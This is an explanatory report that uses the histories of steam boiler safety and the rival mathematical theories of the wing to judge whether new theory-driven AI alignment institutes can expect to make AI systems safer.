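# When Theory Makes an Empirical Science Safer and More Predictable: The Historical Record and Its Lessons for AI Alignment

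## What would it mean for theory to make a science safer, and why are people asking now?

Many technical fields began as crafts. People built things, watched some of them fail and passed on rules about what had worked. Mathematical theory usually came later, often from outsiders. In some fields, it helped practitioners predict and prevent failures. In others, people admired the theories but rarely used them, and occasionally a theory made people confident enough to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

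Artificial intelligence is still largely a craft. A neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of values set during training, and developers cannot in general work out from those values what the network will do. Instead, they train it, test it and correct the faults they find. This is a problem for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because testers mostly find the faults they thought to look for. In 2025 and 2026, some well-known mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists moved into alignment, hoping to give the craft a theoretical basis. Some of them cite history as a reason to expect success, and this report examines that history.

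### The basic terms

A bookshelf is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A *theory* is a set of general statements, usually mathematical, from which people can derive the behaviour of particular systems. The engineers' theory of bending is one, since anyone who knows a shelf's dimensions and material can derive from it the load that will snap that shelf. For a board that rests on a bracket at each end and carries evenly spread books, the breaking load is

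W = 4σbh² / (3L)

where L is the distance between the brackets, b the depth of the board from front to back, h its thickness, and σ the stress (force per unit of area) at which the material breaks. An *empirical law*, by contrast, is a regularity that people have found by measurement and have not yet derived from anything deeper. A carpenter who has seen many shelves sag, and has learned from them how far apart to put the brackets, is using one.

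A *prediction* is a statement about a system's behaviour that someone makes before observing it. Take a chipboard shelf one metre long, 25 centimetres deep and 18 millimetres thick, made of board that breaks at a stress of 11 million newtons per square metre. Before anyone has put a book on it, the formula gives a breaking load of about 1,190 newtons, the weight of some 120 kilograms. A *safety margin* is the gap that people keep between the load they expect a system to meet and the load at which it fails. If the owner expects to store 40 kilograms of books, the margin is 80 kilograms. *Control* is the ability to change a system so that it behaves as intended. The formula helps with this too, because it shows that the breaking load rises with the square of the thickness, so a board twice as thick will carry four times the load.

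The formula rests on *idealisations*, simplifications that people know are false but make so that they can solve the mathematics. Nobody spreads books perfectly evenly, and chipboard weakens after years under load. A *guarantee* is a proof that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. Within the theory of bending, we can prove that the board will not snap if it is as strong as its maker claims and the books are evenly spread and weigh less than 120 kilograms. The *specification* is the precise statement of the property, and this one covers only snapping. The screws may still come out of the wall, which is a different *failure mode*, or way of going wrong.

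### Explanations, numbers and levers

The owner of the shelf can use the theory of bending to explain a collapse after it has happened, to calculate a safe load beforehand, or to choose a thicker board that prevents it. Explaining a collapse makes the next shelf safer only if somebody uses the explanation to set a load limit for that shelf or alter it. A calculated limit also helps only if somebody acts on it.

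The point is obvious for shelves and easy to lose in a science, where the same equations may serve all three purposes and where colleagues often reward a good explanation most. So it helps to put the same four questions to every historical case:

1. What was the danger?
2. What did people derive about that danger from the theory: an explanation, a number in advance, or a way to change the outcome?
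3. How did anyone test it?
4. Did harm fall because of the theory, or for another reason?

The last of these causes the most trouble. Suppose the number of broken shelves fell by half in the twenty years after someone published the theory of bending. Makers might have switched to plywood because it was cheaper, or readers might have moved to e-books. To credit the theory, we would want evidence that designers who used it made shelves that lasted longer than those of designers who did not. We could also make the opposite error and dismiss a correct theory that nobody applied. Such a theory does not reduce accidents, so we cannot distinguish it from a wrong one by the accident figures alone.

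### Mathematicians turn to AI safety

An early gathering, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Its organisers, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". A primary aim was to articulate guiding questions with the help of people at the forefront of AI development. In other words, the field did not yet have an agreed list of problems for mathematicians to work on.

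The talks covered a correspondingly wide range of topics. Marcus Hutter lectured on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what computations a trained network carries out. Vanessa Kosoy, who gave the most talks, presented a theory of how an agent can learn when the world is too complicated for its hypotheses to describe fully. She ended by arguing that alignment still needs conceptual breakthroughs.

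In their abstracts, several speakers acknowledged how far theory lagged behind practice. Peter Bartlett wrote that deep learning, the method behind recent AI, seems to work through different mechanisms from those in classical learning theory. Another speaker reported evidence that a certain sampling method can measure geometric features of very large networks, but said the theoretical reasons were poorly understood.

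By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had a further reason to pay attention to AI, because AI systems had begun to do mathematical research. In May an OpenAI model made a finding in geometry on a problem that Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had tried to solve. In July Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiled a medallist who feared for the future of the field. In October Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) set out the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who had met to discuss what their profession should become. They wanted departments to stop treating theorem production as the main measure of achievement, and they listed AI safety as one purpose of the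 partnerships they hoped to build with industry and government.

Tsimerman was worried about more than his profession. In 2025 he had co-written a paper sorting the ways in which AI might kill all or nearly all of humanity. At the press conference after the prize, he announced that he was going to OpenAI to work on safety. He thought the best place to do such work was inside a machine learning laboratory, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Rieger, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he was taking leave from Toronto and meant to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions. On 26 August, mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) still described him as on his way to OpenAI's safety team.

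Two weeks later, on 8 September, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that Tsimerman would also be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, published two days after Hemmadi's report, names him as a co-founder and describes MAISI as unaffiliated with any larger institution or company, so it is not a branch of OpenAI. Hemmadi presents the institute as a bridge between academic mathematics and AI development, and mentions his job at OpenAI in the same passage. Neither article makes clear whether he kept that job once MAISI began, so the safest reading is that he made two separate commitments within weeks of each other, which may or may not have overlapped.

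MAISI plans to bring up to 30 members of mathematics faculties to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has provided an initial US$10 million, and the first full research semester starts in January 2027. The program will have seminars and working groups, like a university department. Members will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. Tsimerman told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses human intelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable with such problems.

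MAISI's stated aims mix the different kinds of help that theory can give. Hemmadi describes methods for quantifying the risks of AI, which could make something safer if the numbers were right and came early enough. Tsimerman's remarks to Be Giant are mostly about finding out what a network has learned and how it makes decisions. *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), a magazine essay from the end of November, again makes the case in terms of "understanding the theoretical foundation of a problem or technology". Understanding may well lead to numbers and control, but that is a further step, and the historical cases differ on that step.

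A larger organisation, Resolution, started earlier in the year. According to *Resolution*, an entry in Built In Charlotte's company directory, researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from the research group Timaeus founded it in May 2026 with $160 million, sixteen times MAISI's first grant. 80,000 Hours notes that co-founder Geoffrey Irving is Resolution's chief scientist. Resolution is funding experiments as well as theory.

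### RESI's plan and its appeal to history

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, makes the most explicit historical argument of the new organisations. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who had lectured at the Sydney focus period; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start RESI.

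RESI's argument is that testers and red teams (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) can discover failures but cannot establish that a whole class of failures is absent. This is logically correct, since tests cover only a few of a great many situations. RESI's alternative is safety by design, in which researchers specify a safety property in advance and then achieve it with mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before anyone deploys the system. The weak point, as with the bookshelf's wall screws, is that somebody has to have put the right property into the specification.

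RESI promises precise definitions of safety objectives, accounts of what designers can and cannot achieve under explicit assumptions, new mechanisms, and working demonstrations in real systems. It also promises results on composition, meaning whether guarantees for separate parts still hold when the parts form a larger system of models, tools and people. Possible topics for its working groups include verification, delegation, incentives and legal mechanisms, although the founders had not yet settled the topics or chosen the leaders. They intend to use AI agents throughout, to stress-test definitions and to write and check proofs. One objection is that nobody can study a superintelligence that does not exist. The founders reply that cryptographers made progress by analysing what is possible at all, as well as by studying the ciphers of their day.

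RESI draws most of its historical argument from cryptography. In its account, encryption schemes were once improvised, and people constantly broke and patched them. Then researchers found precise definitions of security and invented tools that met them under stated mathematical assumptions. These tools included public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key, and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. RESI says these inventions "have withstood decades of attack".

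That last claim needs a qualification. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US government announced that findings by AI companies had weakened some of the cryptography people now rely on. Such a finding need not refute any proof, since it may instead show that an assumption behind the guarantee is false. Either way, the people relying on the system lose their protection. The claim that matters for AI is about systems in use, and their record may be worse than that of the theorems behind them.

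Early aircraft builders worked by "fly-fix-fly", which meant flying the machine, repairing whatever had gone wrong and flying again. RESI says this lasted until people could model phenomena such as turbulence well enough to design against them. That implies better models caused the change as well as preceding it. The theory of the wing is a good test of this claim, because one mathematical theory of the wing helped designers and another did not. RESI's third example, auctions and contracts, is a single sentence saying that such mechanisms can be robust because they rely on incentives and laws that people understand. It names no danger that auction theory reduced, so it does not answer even the opening question, and auction theory may turn out to have been more useful for raising revenue than for preventing harm.

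All of these are successes chosen by people starting an institute. A list of successes cannot show how often the same approach has failed, or what the failures lacked. History also gives RESI little support on whether the approach is fast enough. On its website, RESI answers that question with "It has to be" and points to periods when cryptography moved quickly. "It has to be" only states a need. The cryptography examples are some evidence, but researchers in that field could state their problems precisely.

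### Can newcomers find the problems that matter?

When Tsimerman announced his move, the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni joked that it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager" (quoted by Rieger). Some alignment researchers have a more serious version of this worry. It came up in the summer of 2026 in the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. A mathematician started the discussion by reporting that leading colleagues were joining OpenAI without having given five minutes' thought to the risk of human extinction.

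One participant, apparently the researcher who writes as TsviBT, doubted that anyone could feasibly direct newcomers to the parts of the alignment problem that matter. In this view, the important questions are not yet mathematical, and they need people who will spend years on something unresolved and keep avoiding the areas where progress comes easily. This participant thought that even three times the past two decades of alignment research would be nowhere near a solution, but allowed that this pessimism might be a delusion. Another participant gave a more technical reason. Some of the problems require proofs about arbitrary programs, which are too varied for anyone to prove much about, and others involve concepts that nobody has managed to define. It is hard to make such problems precise without losing what made them relevant to AI.

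These are opinions in a forum thread, and most of them would be difficult to test. The closest thing to evidence is a recollection in the same thread about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the earliest alignment organisations. Around 2012 to 2014, people at MIRI told mathematicians that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one, and tried to divide it into problems that mathematicians would enjoy. MIRI later mostly gave up hope of finishing its technical agenda in time. This was one attempt by a small organisation, so it does not prove that recruitment must fail, and the new institutes have more money, more famous recruits and far better AI tools. Still, MIRI's experience shows that mathematicians can have well-posed problems to work on and remain far from a safe system.

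Others in the discussion thought the pessimists had overlooked good places to start, including Kosoy's research agenda and Resolution. One of them was building another, Math for AI Safety, a public collection of open problems that grew out of a survey paper for mathematicians. The AI models Claude and GPT had generated more than a hundred pages of these problems under eight research agendas, so a shortage of problems is unlikely to hold the newcomers back. A good mathematician can judge fairly quickly whether a problem in the collection is precise and looks solvable. Judging whether the solution would change how any real AI system behaves takes a different kind of knowledge, and TsviBT doubts whether anyone can pass that knowledge on.

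## Did the theory of heat make steam boilers safe?

People who want a theory of neural networks often compare it to thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work that developed around the steam engine. Daniel Murfet works on singular learning theory, a geometric account of how models learn from data. He has said that when he took it up, he thought it was to AI's new abilities what thermodynamics had been to steam engines. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) proposes a physics-like theory of training called learning mechanics, and notes that steam engines also came before the science that explained them.

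Neither statement is about safety. Murfet was curious about why deep learning worked and paid little attention to its risks until later. Simon and colleagues list the steam engine among their scientific reasons for wanting a theory, and give separate safety reasons, such as the difficulty of regulating a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Steam was once very dangerous and now seldom is, which makes it easy to assume that thermodynamics made it safe. The main danger was the boiler, a closed metal vessel that could burst and scald or crush people nearby. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, a March 1881 article in Scientific American.

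### What Carnot explained

Early steam engineers did feel the lack of a theory, specifically a theory of efficiency. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) gives the example of insulation. James Watt recognised its value as early as 1769, but engineers adopted it only sporadically.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work anyone could get out of a given amount of heat. He found a limit that even a perfect engine cannot pass, and it depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. His successors Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the argument around the conservation of energy, which led to the modern formula:

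largest share of heat that can become work = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. Steam at 150 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure is at about 186°C, or 459 kelvin. If the engine gives off its waste heat at 40°C, or 313 kelvin, the limit is 1 − 313/459, or about 32 per cent. For steam at atmospheric pressure, the limit is 16 per cent.

This formula does not include the thickness of the boiler's plates or the quality of the iron, so a boiler about to burst has the same limit on efficiency as a new one at the same temperature. If anything, the formula is a reason to take more risk, because hotter steam raises the limit but also raises the pressure in the boiler. (Engineers were already raising the pressure to save coal before Carnot.) The theory of heat can also explain why explosions were so violent, because much of the hot water in a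 boiler turns to steam at once when the boiler opens. Predicting when a boiler will burst, however, requires a theory of the metal.

### When does a boiler burst?

Imagine cutting a cylindrical boiler in half along its length. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter times the length. Two strips of metal, one along each cut, hold them together, and the area of each strip is the thickness times the length. Dividing the force by the area gives

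stress = pressure × radius / thickness

In a boiler with a radius of 18 inches and plates a quarter of an inch thick, steam at 150 psi puts a stress of 150 × 18 / 0.25, or 10,800 psi, on the plates. Solid wrought iron plate broke at very roughly 50,000 psi, almost five times that stress. But boilermakers joined the plates with rivets, and a seam with a single row of rivets had little more than half the strength of solid plate, say 28,000 psi. The boiler will therefore burst at about 390 psi, which leaves a safety margin of 240 psi.

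Suppose corrosion eats away half the thickness. The stress doubles to 21,600 psi, the bursting pressure falls to about 195 psi, and the margin shrinks by four-fifths, to 45 psi. The boiler may look much the same from outside. An inspector can use the same arithmetic to design a test, which is to fill the boiler with cold water and pump it up to one and a half times the working pressure, or 225 psi. The new boiler will hold and the corroded one will split. Water hardly compresses, so the split is far less dangerous than a steam explosion.

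### The French put the formula into law

France regulated boilers this way before it had suffered any explosions. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, describes how the interior minister tried in 1823 to ban high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists objected, and the government turned to the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. A commission that included Pierre-Simon Laplace and André-Marie Ampère proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach and two plates of an alloy that would melt if the steam became too hot. In 1828 an official circular added a minimum thickness:

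t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here d is the boiler's diameter and n is the pressure in atmospheres. If t is in millimetres and d is in centimetres, which best fits the rest of the French rules, this is the stress formula rearranged, with 3 millimetres added. The example boiler would need plates about 20 millimetres thick, whereas a quarter of an inch is just over 6 millimetres. The French wanted boilers to be ten times as strong as their working pressure required, while an association of British boiler owners later recommended five times.

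French law fixed the thickness of boiler plates in advance, using sound mechanics. Yet in the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 French boilers exploded each year, roughly the same rate as in Britain, which had no such law. Fressoz reports that French critics blamed most accidents on poor maintenance as early as 1830. Thicker plates took longer to wear thin, but the state's mining engineers could miss the wear because they inspected each boiler once a year and only from the outside.

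The rule may have done more good through the designs it encouraged. Wide boilers needed thick, expensive plates, and Fressoz thinks this helped to bring about Julien Belleville's water-tube boiler, in which the water runs through narrow pipes. Because the pipes have a small radius, the pressure puts less stress on their walls. *Steam*, a handbook from the boilermaker Babcock & Wilcox, explains that the damage from a rupture is also likely to stay local, because the water is divided into small portions.

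### The Philadelphia experiments

In the United States the worst explosions happened on steamboats. People disagreed about the cause, and each theory implied a different precaution. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that newly added water flashed into steam when it reached overheated metal. Many steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

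In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, took up the question, and the Treasury paid for experiments. This was the first time the federal government had funded private research, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. One group, under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache, built a 14-inch glass boiler to watch the water and a 3-foot iron one inside a brick furnace. They found that water did not decompose in a boiler. When they injected water into hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and more water lowered it further. Then they took boilers to an abandoned quarry and slowly raised the pressure until the boilers burst. The explosions were as destructive as any that people had blamed on a sudden jump in pressure.

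Bache's group also tested the melting alloys that French law required. Pressure squeezed out some of the ingredients, and the remaining metal no longer melted at the right temperature. The device that Laplace and Ampère's commission had recommended could therefore fail when it was needed. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a tube, where it would be exposed to the heat but not the pressure.

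A second group, under Walter Johnson, built a machine to pull metal samples apart at high temperatures. The stress formula was of limited use without these measurements. An engineer could use it to calculate a stress of 10,800 psi, but only measurement could show whether hot iron would bear it. The two groups' experiments disproved several explanations and supplied some empirical laws, but drew little on Carnot's work.

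### What Congress did with the results

The Institute submitted its reports in 1836 and 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties, but Congress passed no law. After the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 150 people, the House passed a bill that the Senate had already approved.

The 1838 Act was weak. It required two inspections a year but set no criteria for them (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). Inspectors' only income was the $5 that boat owners paid them for each visit. Few people on the rivers could have read the Institute's report, because only 500 copies were printed outside the Institute's own journal. A government summary in 1849 had a print run of 10,000.

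The 1852 Act was much stronger. It limited working pressure to 110 psi and required inspectors to test every passenger boat's boilers each year with water at one and a half times their working pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and keep their boilers supplied with water.

Two of the 1852 Act's main remedies, a locked safety valve and pressure tests, predated the Philadelphia experiments. Invention & Technology reports that a Philadelphia city panel recommended both in 1817. The panel had reached no conclusion about why boilers exploded, and it borrowed the idea of testing from gunsmiths, who tested their barrels the same way. The experiments could still add a reason to trust these remedies.

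The Evans safety guard, the most scientific of the new precautions, had the worst reception. It was a warning device built around the same kind of melting alloy that Bache had studied. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), the Treasury had it installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, but it apparently did not work well, and the engineers who had to use it called it "humbug". They had got rid of it by the early 1860s.

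### Why did explosions become rarer?

Langlois and colleagues compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their yearly rates gives about 43 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–32, 9 in 1845–52 and 2 in 1853–60. Most of the fall came before the strong law. They credit better workmanship and equipment, including the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was at the dock. Older pumps stopped with the engines, and most explosions happened at or near docks. Rivermen knew from experience that low water in the boilers was dangerous, though they could not correctly explain why.

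The 1852 Act made a further difference. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and got an average of about 6.4 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853–60, but the actual rate was about 2.4. They found no effect from the 1838 Act. They also tested for an improvement starting in 1850, just after the government had distributed its summary of the science, and found no significant effect. This counts somewhat against their suggestion that federal research may have mattered more than regulation. Still, there were only a few explosions a year by then, and the Act introduced several measures at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Langlois and colleagues think the water-pressure test was especially important. The Evans guard was also in use during the safest years, but it worked badly, so it is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

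British factories relied on boiler inspections that the law did not require. In the 1850s the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester whose inspectors visited members' boilers and reported defects. He believed that boilers exploded for ordinary mechanical reasons, and the association's chief engineer liked to quote a colleague who said that "boilers burst because they are not strong enough". In an 1863 letter reproduced by Electric Scotland, Fairbairn counted three accidents in eight years among an average of 1,600 boilers, or about 2.3 a year per 10,000 boilers.

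Commercial insurers soon copied the idea and attracted far more customers. One charged 17 shillings a year for inspecting a boiler and only 3 for insuring it. Fressoz finds that insured boilers exploded at a rate of about 2 per 10,000, a third of the national rate in the 1860s. Some of that difference may be because careful owners were more likely to buy insurance. But the national total of explosions also fell in the 1870s as inspection spread, even though the number of boilers grew.

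Fairbairn also wanted the association to do theoretical research. His colleagues struck it out of the programme, so he did it himself. In many boilers the fire burned inside a tube, which the steam pressure tended to crush. As he wrote in *On the Resistance of Tubes to Collapse*, engineers had no law for calculating how strong such a tube should be. He crushed tubes of different sizes under water pressure and found that longer ones were weaker. Two stiff iron rings would divide a 24-foot tube into 8-foot lengths and roughly triple its resistance to collapse. This is the clearest case in this history of a general law giving engineers a way to prevent explosions, and it came from measurement. Even so, the association had trouble persuading boiler owners in Cornwall to fit the rings, because the owners were sure that boilers burst only when short of water.

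Between 1882 and 1892, according to figures Fressoz collected, about 20 boilers per 10,000 exploded each year in the United States, 4.9 in Britain, 4.8 in France and 2.2 in Germany. Engineers in all four countries could read the same physics, so differences in theory cannot account for the ninefold gap between the United States and Germany. Fressoz blames part of the American figure on cheap, badly supervised boilers in remote sawmills. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers did not publish its boiler code until 1914, too late to explain the European improvement, and Design World describes considerable opposition from industry even then. The code may well have helped in America afterwards. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) notes that catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare, and that for many decades engineers made progress largely by learning from accidents.

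### Did science have to catch up first?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, draws a more favourable lesson for science in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. She writes that new technology has often advanced faster than the science behind it, and that accidents have always increased until science and engineering caught up. In her example, steam engineers quickly learned a lot about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but understood little about corrosion or what caused explosions. Their safety devices failed because of these gaps, and accident rates fell rapidly only well after the middle of the nineteenth century.

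She is right that progress in thermodynamics did not bring progress on explosions, and the Evans guard fits her account of failed devices. Her timing fits less well on the western rivers, where the rate had fallen by about four-fifths before the 1852 Act. It also matters whether "caught up" refers to knowledge or practice, because the Franklin Institute had disproved the main false theories by 1836, but most boats ran as before for years afterwards. Science contributed the stress formula, the measured strength of iron and Fairbairn's rings, and the inspections that worked relied on some of this. We can't calculate how much of the fall was due to this science, because nobody recorded which boilers were designed using it. There is no sign that the theory of heat itself contributed.

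Leveson became interested in steam through her work on software, which she thinks has also outrun its science. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, her paper comparing the two, appeared in the newsletter of the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society (IEEE PSES, 2021). One of her examples resembles the boiler devices. Engineers protect machinery against a broken part by adding a spare, and NASA tried the same with software by putting two versions of the control program on an experimental aircraft. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control program worked perfectly.

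## Why did one mathematical theory of the wing help aircraft designers and another not?

The theory of heat did not reduce boiler explosions because it addressed a different problem. The wing allows a closer comparison, because two groups of able mathematicians both tried to work out how much lift a wing produces. In the early twentieth century, researchers trained at Cambridge used the physicist Lord Rayleigh's model of airflow, while researchers at Göttingen in Germany used a model called circulation. Both models left out air friction and both were mathematically sound, but only circulation gave designers numbers they could use.

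Aircraft builders did not wait for either group. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, the Wright brothers worked by trial and error and built their own wind tunnel because the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong. Manufacturers went on to build tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about why wings worked, according to Flying magazine.

### Two ways to get lift from frictionless air

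Physicists already had equations for air with friction, the Navier–Stokes equations, but nobody could solve them for a wing. So mathematicians studied an *ideal fluid*, which has no friction and cannot be compressed. In the simplest flow, the fluid parts in front of a body and closes up behind it, and the pressures on the body cancel. The body meets no drag and a wing gets no lift, so any usable theory had to add something to this flow.

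Rayleigh's model added a wake. In it, the air breaks away at the front and rear edges of a flat plate tilted slightly to the wind, and two surfaces stream back from those edges with still air between them. The air's speed jumps at each surface, so this kind of flow became known as discontinuous. The oncoming air slows against the underside of the plate and presses on it harder than the still air presses on the top, which pushes the plate upwards and slightly back.

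Engineers express such a force as a coefficient, which is the force divided by the wing's area and by half the air density times the speed squared. For a plate at angle a to the wind, Rayleigh's model gives

coefficient = 2π sin a / (4 + π sin a)

In the circulation model, the air stays attached to the wing. We can think of it as two flows added together: a straight stream, and a circular flow that runs backwards over the top of the wing and forwards underneath. Above the wing the two flows add up and the air moves faster. Below it they oppose each other and the air moves more slowly. Pressure in an ideal fluid is lower where the fluid moves faster, so the wing gets a push from below:

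lift per unit of span = ρVΓ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed of the wing and Γ is the circulation, the strength of the circular flow. We need Γ to use the formula, but the equations of an ideal fluid allow any value. Wilhelm Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia chose the one value for which air leaves the sharp rear edge smoothly instead of turning back around it. For a flat plate of width c from front to back, that value is πcV sin a. Substituting it into the formula gives a lift coefficient of 2π sin a.

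At an angle of attack of 5 degrees, Rayleigh's lift coefficient is about 0.13 and the circulation coefficient is about 0.55. For a plate 1.5 metres wide in a wind of 30 metres per second, Rayleigh's model gives about 106 newtons of lift per metre of span, and the circulation model gives about 453. A designer who trusted Rayleigh's figure would think the aircraft needed wings about four times as large.

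Wind tunnel tests showed that the circulation formula was closer at small angles, where thin wing sections typically produce around nine-tenths of the lift it gives, or about 0.5 in this example. The engineer Fred Starr, in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, a review of a history of the rivalry, says that Kutta's assumption gave a good prediction of lift and that the German work also predicted how pressure varied over the wing. The circulation theory works well at small angles because the air stays attached to the wing. At steep angles the air breaks away, roughly as in Rayleigh's model, but his figures are still poor. For a long plate square to the wind, his coefficient is 0.88, less than half the measured value, because the pressure in a real wake drops below that of the surrounding air.

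### What Prandtl gave designers

The Cambridge researchers were troubled that the circulation model's own equations ruled out the circulation it relied on, since air in an ideal fluid that starts without circulation can never acquire any. Ludwig Prandtl, the leading figure at Göttingen, offered a physical explanation. Friction matters in a thin *boundary layer* next to the wing's surface, and beyond it the air behaves almost like an ideal fluid. When a wing starts to move, air from this layer rolls up into a vortex behind the rear edge. The wing moves away from the vortex, and an opposite circulation remains around the wing. This argument was reasonable, but nobody had derived it from the Navier–Stokes equations.

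Prandtl then dealt with the fact that real wings have ends. High-pressure air from below escapes around the tips and forms two trailing vortices, which push down the air around the wing. The wing therefore flies in air that is sinking slightly, which reduces its lift and tilts the lift backwards. The backward part is called induced drag, and it would exist even if air had no friction. If the lift is spread along the wing in the most favourable way,

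induced drag = 2W² / (πρV²b²)

where W is the aircraft's weight and b its wingspan. An aircraft that weighs 10,000 newtons, with a span of 10 metres and a speed of 40 metres per second, has an induced drag of about 325 newtons. With a span of 12 metres this falls to 226 newtons. A designer could therefore work out on paper how much engine power a longer wing would save, and weigh that against the extra structure. Designers could also take wind-tunnel measurements of a short wing and convert them for a long one.

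These calculations mostly improved performance, but one also mattered for safety. Prandtl's theory shows how lift varies along the wing, which a designer needs to know to calculate how strong the wing must be where it joins the body. But the theory could not predict a stall, in which a wing tilts too steeply, the air breaks away from its surface and much of the lift disappears. According to Flying, the British were preoccupied with stalling and wanted a theory that worked at any angle, while Prandtl concentrated on the small range of angles at which aircraft normally fly. The British had arguably chosen the problem that mattered more to a pilot's safety, but it was too hard for them to solve.

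### Why did the British hold out?

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had worked out the basics of circulation in the 1890s. He later sat on the government's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, but Starr says he made no headway there and soon resigned. Even after the British found that their own theory was failing, they resisted the German one for more than a decade, according to Chicago Reference. In 1925 Richard Southwell, one of the British theorists, told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why a wing lifts.

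Opinion was already changing by then. In June 1925, the mathematician Sydney Chapman recommended a note by Geoffrey Ingram Taylor on the connection between lift and circulation, according to the Royal Society's record of his report (*Referee's report by Sydney Chapman, on an appendix to a paper*, 1925). The note appeared the next year with an experimental study of the air around a wing. Starr gives Hermann Glauert, an English researcher whose father was German, most of the credit for Britain's conversion.

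David Bloor, a sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the history that Starr reviewed. He thinks the difference between the two groups was more than luck, and he uses social causes to explain the German success as well as the British failure. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, which summarises his project, notes that the British knew of the German work and found it "unattractive and unhelpful". Most of the British were mathematical physicists from Cambridge, whereas the Germans were mathematically skilled engineers from technical colleges. On this view, Cambridge training taught people to want a derivation from the basic equations, while German training taught them to value an approximation that worked.

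Some of the evidence fits other explanations. Starr accepts that the committee had a good mathematical reason for its doubts. The war cut Britain off from new German publications until 1918. Lanchester was also hard to understand. Prandtl himself complained that Lanchester's treatment made "a very great demand on the reader's intuitive perceptions", a remark quoted in *Book Review*, the AI safety company Conjecture's discussion of Olivier Darrigol's history of fluid mechanics. *Book Review* adds that Rayleigh published a paper in 1877 on the flight of a spinning tennis ball, from which people could apparently have derived the theory of the wing. Nobody noticed this for a long time, which looks more like an oversight than a matter of taste.

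*What Strong Sociologists can Learn from Critical Realism* (2014), an appreciative but in many ways critical essay, uses *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* as a test case. Critical realists also object, on philosophical grounds, that any explanation of a theory's success must include the way the world is. This seems right for the wing. Social history may explain who accepted circulation and when, but the formula matched the wind tunnel results because of how air moves. Bloor's account is still a plausible explanation of the delay. The British were correct that nobody had derived circulation from the basic equations, but they were wrong to treat this as a reason not to use it. With only two groups to compare, though, we can't separate the effect of training from the effects of war, Lanchester's prose and Prandtl's talent.

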